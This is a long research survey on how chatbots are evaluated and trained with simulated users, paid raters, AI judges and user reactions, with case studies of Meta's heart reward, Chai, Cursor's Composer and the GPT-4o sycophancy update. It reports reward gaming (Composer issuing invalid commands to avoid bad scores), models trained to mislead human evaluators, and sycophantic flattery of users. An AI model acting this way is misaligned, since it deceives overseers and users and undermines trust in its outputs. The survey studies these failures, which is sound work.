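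Even when a judge has no connection to the users, its verdicts may depend on what it is told they will lead to. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three models judged the same 1,520 responses for safety, with and without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. The sentence said either that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. With the sentence included, the judges flagged on average about three percentage points fewer of the safety-test responses as unsafe. In the largest shift on one of the main safety tests, the share of subtly harmful responses that one judge flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. This happened when the sentence mentioned release to millions of users, which should have made a careful judge stricter. A keyword search of that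 judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

The average effect is small, and some verdicts moved the other way. Developers can avoid the most obvious version of the problem by not telling the judge what its scores are for. But a capable judge might guess this, and an agent might learn to mention the stakes in its answers.

### What simulated users can establish

Simulated users can show what a training method does when users have a given weakness. Williams and colleagues simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, and found that ordinary training teaches a model to identify those users, even when they are rare, and that the model can still learn another way to please them when a filter is used. Those conclusions depend more on the training method than on how realistic the users are. But the experiments can't establish how many real people have such weaknesses. The booking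 tool failed far more often than a real one would, and simulated users who tried something harmful, such as a drug, had unrealistically good outcomes. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the results don't show whether months of contact would change what a person wants.

Simulated users can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with the real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and people considering a Chinese matchmaking service. The simulated customers behaved much like the real customers who eventually paid. But real customers who didn't pay showed resistance in 25.1% of the messages examined, while their simulated counterparts did so in only 13.5%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers kept considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent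 trained on such simulated customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations and had a language model write the user's next message. Real users who replied disputed the chatbot's view 20.5% of the time when it had challenged theirs and 8.2% of the time when it had agreed with them. The simulated users did so 27.1% of the time in both cases, because they reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a view that another model judged to be wrong, 12.2% of real users objected, compared with 58.1% of simulated ones. An agent trained on these simulated users would therefore get less reward for flattering mistaken people than it would from real users. Some other simulators came closer to real users, so developers have to test each one for the reaction their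 experiment depends on.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real participants. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the real ones, and more capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically.

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated judge against people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, it preferred the same shop as most of the 30 participants. With so few scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time. The participants in both studies were also partly playing a role, because the researchers had told them what they needed to buy and none of them had to live with the product.

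## Studies comparing paid raters with the users affected

Paid raters are the separate evaluators developers use most. They react as people do, which simulated users often don't. They also don't talk with the chatbot for months, so it has less opportunity to change their tastes than Bob's. But they don't know Bob, and they won't see what happens when he acts on the chatbot's advice.

### What anonymity prevents

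Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to recognise the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for encouraging bad habits. They think paid raters are harder to exploit than users. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate a given answer, so it can't target one rater's particular weaknesses and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Suppose that most raters give 7 points to sensible advice about gambling and 2 to encouragement to gamble, while gullible raters give 4 to sensible advice and 10 to encouragement. A chatbot that could recognise the gullible raters would encourage gambling whenever one of them was judging, but one that couldn't would have to give everyone the same kind of answer. If 2% of raters are gullible, encouragement averages 2.2 points and sensible advice 6.9. Encouragement averages more than sensible advice only if more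 than about 45% of raters are gullible.

Anonymity protects well against weaknesses that few raters have, but not against those that most share, such as overlooking subtle errors when hurried. A persuasive transcript can still sway the rater.

Williams and colleagues mention one exception, which is when raters chat with the model themselves, as crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgments collected by the AI company Anthropic. These raters are almost in the position of users, because their messages reveal things about them and the model can adapt its answers to what it learns. Developers could avoid this by having one worker write the messages and another judge the answers.

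### Hiring raters and measuring their agreement

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI organised the rating for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It selected applicants who did well on a test of how well they spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers provides 36 comparisons.

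Ratings depend on the guidelines as much as on the people who apply them. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same labeler could therefore rate an answer highly during training and mark it down in the final evaluation.

InstructGPT might have learned the quirks of these 40 people. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had called it "perilous" to test a model on the raters who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model satisfies those raters. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired more labelers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups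 and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

Labelers' individual quirks therefore seem to have contributed little. But the held-out labelers came from the same companies and did the same kind of task, so they probably shared most of the original labelers' weaknesses, and the test can't detect a trick that works on both groups.

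Labelers often disagree. The original InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the held-out labelers 77.3%, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar 72% for its labelers. Its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed.

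If two raters each pick the better answer with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 73% then means that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 93%. In practice, taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help.

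The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes, so high agreement among raters is poor evidence that they are hard to fool. Raters can also apply different standards from the people who hired them. In the 2019 paper, the researchers gave labelers instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but the two groups agreed only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25% agreement.

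Most of the cost of paid ratings is the raters' time. At three minutes each, 100,000 answers take 5,000 hours to rate. Rating each answer once would cost $60,000 at $12 an hour, the rate paid in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026). Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, judging all 100,000 answers once would cost between $150,000 and $300,000. Users' reactions cost a company nothing extra, which is one reason OpenAI and Meta have also trained on them.

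### Raters who approve wrong answers

The study by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence that training can teach a model to fool people who have no stake in its answers. Their evaluators judged the same 250 questions before and after the model's training, without knowing which version had written an answer, and nobody saw a question twice. After training, the evaluators made more mistakes as well as approving more answers:

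| Task | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes for each answer, and after the model was trained they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward model, made more mistakes after the training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

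The two question-answering reward models learned from people other than the evaluators whom Wen and colleagues hired. One learned from evaluators with no time limit, and the other from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The trained model still fooled the hired evaluators. This is what one would expect if it had learned to exploit weaknesses that people share, and it shows why a test on held-out raters isn't enough.

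For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, instead of using human judgments in training. They chose this rule because a pilot study showed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The rule predicted evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another evaluator did. Training also made the programs harder to read, which made evaluators rely even more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet evaluators caught the original model's mistake more easily.

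A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded truly correct outputs instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. They also tried to catch misleading programs with a detector that reads a network's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with the flawed reward.

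The models had only 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might persuade people more effectively or be right more often. Williams and colleagues consider the results a conservative estimate of what happens with users, because a model can know much more about them.

Users do have one advantage over paid raters, because they may eventually find out what happened. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues, for example, learned whether their purchase suited them. A rater who judges only the transcript usually doesn't learn the outcome.

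### Flattery seen from inside and outside

Users and outsiders can disagree even when both know the facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in personal advice by testing eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that without bins, visitors should take their rubbish home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins regrettable.

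Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or critical. The table shows the effect of flattery on seven-point scales:

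| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with friendly or neutral replies | +2.04 | −1.45 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering advice more and were more willing to seek it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI lowered participants' trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

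These differences are between flattery and disapproval, so they don't show how far either departs from neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. All participants were in the United States, and the outcomes were stated intentions and messages, not delivered apologies.

People who only imagined being in a conflict preferred the flattering reply by at least as much as people discussing their own lives. This is the most awkward result for developers, because it suggests that a paid rater who tries to judge an answer as the user would can acquire the user's preference for flattery. The Reddit readers had instead judged who was in the wrong. The experiments didn't include outsiders who rated the replies from their own point of view, so they don't show how much developers would gain by asking raters to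 do that.

### What raters don't know about the user

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers hadn't written the prompts and could misread what the people who wrote them wanted. The researchers originally asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

Such speculation is hardest when the same advice is safe for one person and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked three leading chatbots for advice on health and money. They paid people with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in these fields to describe clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for one of these clients.

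For highly vulnerable clients, giving the judge the client's circumstances lowered the score for identical answers from about 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For medium-vulnerability clients, the score fell by about one point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice. For low-vulnerability clients, the judge without context was, if anything, slightly too strict.

Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts to each question, choosing either the facts users said they were most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice closed the gap. An AI model did all the judging, because consistent human ratings would have required extensively trained specialists. The scores therefore show that a judge's verdict can depend heavily on context, but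 not how large the difference would be for human raters.

Human raters struggle to see a conversation as the user does. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), outsiders rated transcripts on many qualities. Once the researchers combined several raters' scores, the ratings of usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable, but those of rapport and humanness were much less so. Scores for many of the qualities also rose and fell together, as if raters had formed one general impression and used it for everything.

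Outside raters can agree with each other and still miss what the user needed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that carry out computer tasks for simulated users. Two people who saw the dialogue and final answer, but not the original task, rated how satisfactory the results were. Their ratings agreed more with those of an outside AI judge than with those of the simulated user, which knew the full task. But the simulated user's ratings better separated successes from failures.

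Even users are imperfect judges of their own experience. In *AttuneBench* (2026), raters predicted how participants had rated their own conversations, and one rater turned out to have been a participant. Weeks later, this rater matched 80.5% of their own earlier yes-or-no ratings, compared with an average of 73.4% for other people's conversations. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between users and outsiders is ordinary inconsistency, which more context would not remove.

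Developers could give raters a profile of the user, though this would reduce the user's privacy. Profiles would help most with people like the highly vulnerable clients. But a profile of Bob written after the chatbot has converted him to conspiracy theories will describe a man who loves them, so the rater would also need his earlier history.

### Do raters teach models to flatter?

If raters like flattery as much as users do, training on their judgments should make models sycophantic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation by analyzing the judgments in HH-RLHF. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer agreed with the user's beliefs, and used these features to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter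 reward model. When the other features were equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that agreed with the user.

Two papers from late 2026 question how much this preference matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with somebody who is right isn't sycophantic. They scored answers in three datasets for how strongly they agreed with the user, and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement:

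| Dataset | Who judged | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Under the formula that reward models use for comparisons, a 59% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 0.36 points. This advantage is small, and part of it is justified because agreement was often more popular when the user was right.

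The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains on users' own judgments. When users made invalid moral claims, the users of Chatbot Arena clearly favoured answers that supported them, while the hired annotators did so only slightly or not at all. But the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using outsiders, who have no stake in the answers.

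The other paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), measured sycophancy at different stages of training. It tested three open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published versions from each stage. The models learned first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that judges prefer. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions from the imitation stage already scored at least 92% as high as the versions from after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

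Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones. The preference data therefore did push towards sycophancy, as the 2023 paper would predict, but most of the sycophancy was already present before the models were trained on that data.

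Raters could still be partly responsible for the sycophancy. More capable models had written many of the example answers, and those models had themselves been through preference training. A new model that imitates the examples could therefore learn raters' preference for agreement indirectly. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, because the developers of those models don't publish their training data. They found less of the sycophantic pattern in a separate dataset of human preferences than in the models' training data, but they describe this check as preliminary.

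The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure it and found that none of the studies they examined asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic to them. The measures can also move in opposite directions. After one of Yang and colleagues' models learned from example answers, it became less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure but more likely to agree with the user's opinions.

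On this evidence, raters' preferences probably contribute to sycophancy but are not its main source in small open models, so replacing users with paid raters would remove only part of the problem. Developers would also have to examine the example answers and find raters who mark down unwarranted agreement, not just raters who are indifferent to it.

### Whose judgment, and AI in the rater's place

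A separate evaluator brings its own values. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and more than 96% of their data was in English. Their screening test narrowed the group further by selecting for sensitivity as the researchers understood it. Community Alignment used a broader group of annotators from five countries, but a majority of them could still overrule Derek's view of his own ambition.

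Language models are increasingly used as raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, human raters guessed which of two systems a user would have found more satisfying. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with two AI judges 76.3% of the time on average. By the same formula as before, raters who agree with each other 65% of the time would each agree with the typical verdict about 77% of the time. The AI judges were therefore about as good at predicting the human raters' opinions as a judge could be. The study couldn't show whether those raters were right about the users, because its users were simulated.

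AI judges may be less noisy than people but no more independent of the agent. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.3 write about 9,000 replies to people's posts and then score them. An independent model, Qwen3.8-Max, also scored them. GPT-5.3's scores showed eight differences between its replies to people who were venting and its replies to others, and seven of these also appeared in Qwen3.8-Max's scores. This agreement is reassuring about this use of self-scoring, unless both models' scores favor the same kinds of replies.

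An AI judge also follows its guidelines very literally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a small model on rules for 20 values they had chosen as likely to encourage agreement, and on rules for the opposite values. The first set produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. The three-point difference is small, and developers can find its cause by reading the rules, which they can't do with a human rater's taste for agreement.

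## Records of chatbots trained on user reactions

Some companies train chatbots on their users' reactions, so the chatbot's reward comes from the judgments of the people it talks to. Their records cover far more real conversations than any laboratory study. But the companies were mostly trying to improve a product and rarely measured whether the chatbot had changed its users.

### The case for user reactions

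Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that paid annotators are the wrong judges for a consumer chatbot. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a model trained on their ratings learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. Users have their own goals and know things about their situation that annotators don't.

Reactions are also free and plentiful. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant called Composer, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions for each new version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite well in training but not the programmer, so learning from real users avoids the errors of simulated ones. They also expect real users to expose cheating that would raise a model's score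 in a simulation, because people with work to do are less forgiving of it.

On their account, a higher reward means a better model if the reward reflects what users want. This is more plausible for code than for conversation, because a programmer soon finds out whether a program runs. Once Bob has come to believe a conspiracy theory, he would happily give a thumbs-up to content that promotes it.

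### Continued chat at Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on whether users kept chatting after each message, whether they asked for a different reply, and how many stars they gave. The chatbot wrote four replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest, without changing the chatbot itself.

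The researchers then gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

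Chai wanted users to return, but it did not train on return rates directly, because each measurement takes a month. The reward for continued chat lengthened conversations most but brought back the fewest users, so keeping users chatting does not necessarily make them return. Neither conversation length nor return rate shows whether users were better off. The paper treats engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and does not examine whether users benefit.

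Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted whether a message would get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A model that predicted whether it would get at least three stars increased conversation length by 9.8%, apparently because avoiding bad messages matters more than finding the best ones.

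Irvine and colleagues hoped to go further by alternately training the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. The reward model would then learn from people whom the chatbot had already affected. Recording Bob's preferences again after his conversion has the same problem.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a message to attach a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This link was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot that day. But the link doesn't show that earning hearts makes people return, because people who already like a chatbot will presumably both give hearts and return.

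The method had four steps:

1. The researchers collected a million chatbot messages with the conversation before each. They over-represented messages with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the right one higher 85% of the time.
3. They compared its predictions with live results for ten versions of the chatbot. Its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts.
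4. They trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' judgments. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

They then assigned users at random to the three resulting chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
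|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million messages. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were independent, although one enthusiastic user may send dozens. Their interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 19%, and it would include zero if accounting for repeat users raised the variance by a fifth. The larger increase would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as high.

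The correlation of 0.95 is high, but the ten versions had not trained on hearts, so it doesn't show that the reward model stays accurate once a chatbot is trained to score well on it. In this case it stayed fairly accurate, as its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained chatbots, not much more than hearts did. The chatbots did earn more hearts, so the problem was what people give hearts for, not the usual over-optimisation of a frozen reward model.

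People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. These farewells had mostly come at the end of pleasant conversations, but the reward model rewarded the farewells themselves. The chatbot with the highest weight on hearts overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. In another example, a heart-trained chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

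Chai's reward for continued chat would have had the opposite effect, because it counts the last message before a user leaves as a failure. Whether a chatbot prolongs conversations or cuts them short can therefore depend on which user reaction its developers chose to train on.

Han and colleagues found that their reward model, which was based on users' heart reactions, was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Training the chatbot with this reward model mainly made it more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

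Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but reward-model scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. Under the formula such models use for comparisons, an answer that scores 0.25 points lower should win 44% of the time instead of 50%, which is a modest loss. Safety violations on prompts designed to provoke them rose by over a percentage point even at the lower weight. Han and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the 28% increase as achieved while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

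### Adding rewards and setting limits

Meta relied on the annotators' rewards to keep the hearts in check. Whether that works depends on the weights. Suppose that a flattering reply beats an honest one by two points on users' reactions and loses by one point on the annotators' reward. If users' reactions have a share $w$ of the total weight, flattery's advantage is

$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1,$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds one third. Just below that share, training favours the honest reply, and just above it, the flattering one. The gap between the two replies differs from one conversation to the next, so raising $w$ gradually tips more conversations towards flattery.

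In Meta's training, each reward also had its own set of prompts. The prompts for hearts carried no direct penalty for unhelpful answers, including needless goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness. A goodbye would then qualify if the user was leaving, but not if they had just arrived.

This would probably fix the farewells, since annotators can easily spot their faults. But subtler flattery could still get through, as borderline answers did when Williams and colleagues tested an outside veto.

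### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot trained on user reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't explain what the primary reward measured.

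OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

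*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful before the A/B test, in which users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people. After the rollback, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

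This is good evidence about the decision to release. Users' reactions favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days, and people who judged it against written principles had noticed something wrong. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show how often such vague doubts are mistaken.

It's also unclear why the test users liked what other users complained about. Fortune quotes a suggestion that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but become annoying when they are everywhere. It's also possible that most users liked the update and a vocal minority didn't. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback, which fits the first explanation better.

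### What caused the flattery?

The evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once. To separate the effects of three changes, it would have had to train eight versions, one for each combination, and measure how sycophantic each was. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and that each of these changes had looked beneficial. But those tests couldn't show which change made the model more sycophantic if they didn't measure sycophancy.

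The rollback doesn't settle the question either, because the restored version, called GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. So if the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't have been the only source of the flattery.

Users had still influenced GG, however. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reprints a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. According to people who worked on the model, early versions that relied heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected with visitors to LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Some staff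 had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

Some of the flattery may also have come from training on example answers, as seems to have happened in the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested. OpenAI's updates include such training, and other models wrote some of the answers. Without measurements of GPT-4o at each stage of training, nobody outside the company can tell how much each stage contributed.

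The thumbs reward probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI, which had access to the training details, blamed the weight given to user feedback, and simulations by Williams and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. But the public record doesn't show how large the effect was, or whether the same reward would have done harm alongside a stronger primary reward.

### Company practice in 2026

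OpenAI kept using user reactions after the rollback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release for bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In December 2025, when Google's models were gaining on ChatGPT, Altman told staff to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals", the Journal reports. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

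OpenAI then had a commercial reason to continue. In 2026, according to The Information, its leaders told investors that growth had recovered thanks to updates that made ChatGPT warmer and better at work tasks. OpenAI's accounts describe user reactions as both a reward and a release test, with expert judgment and the company's written principles as checks. The accounts don't include how much weight each gets, so outsiders can't tell whether user reactions or the checks usually prevail when they conflict.

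Cursor uses reactions more directly. In March 2026, it described a process that turns users' behaviour into rewards, updates its Composer model, tests it and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. The new version also responded 10% faster, which may account for some of the improvement. At Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

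Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer exploited its reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid a bad score by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring detected this, and the developers changed the reward.

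Neither exploit required the model to change what programmers wanted, and both left clear traces in the records. A gradual change in users' tastes would be harder to notice because the usual sign of trouble is user dissatisfaction.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic warn that training on ratings like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they studied could create bad incentives. They say that human feedback is still central to training language models, although developers now often add synthetic data based on written principles. At Meta, Han and colleagues recommended using predicted heart reactions to help decide which chatbot versions to release, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

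User reactions can still influence a chatbot after they are removed from the reward if they decide which version a company releases. Suppose a company makes five candidates that differ at random in how much they flatter, and releases the one users like best. If users' liking depends entirely on flattery, the released version will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. The next round can start from that version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of its launch, so the effects of this selection could add up even if no model were trained on thumbs-up ratings.

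### What the ratings can and can't show

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might leave people with false beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they examined. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

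In some conversations, people seemed to have been harmed already. In one group of about 50, they had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other false stories that the chatbot had endorsed. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still believed the stories. Among rated conversations, those with signs of such beliefs also had a larger share of thumbs-up than average. These people are the most similar to Bob in the records, though a transcript can't show what they would have believed without the chatbot.

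Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's judgment or sent messages it had written for them, and this seemed to have gone badly. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues had a similar result, but Sharma and colleagues often identified the cases that went badly by users' expressions of regret, which makes low ratings unsurprising.

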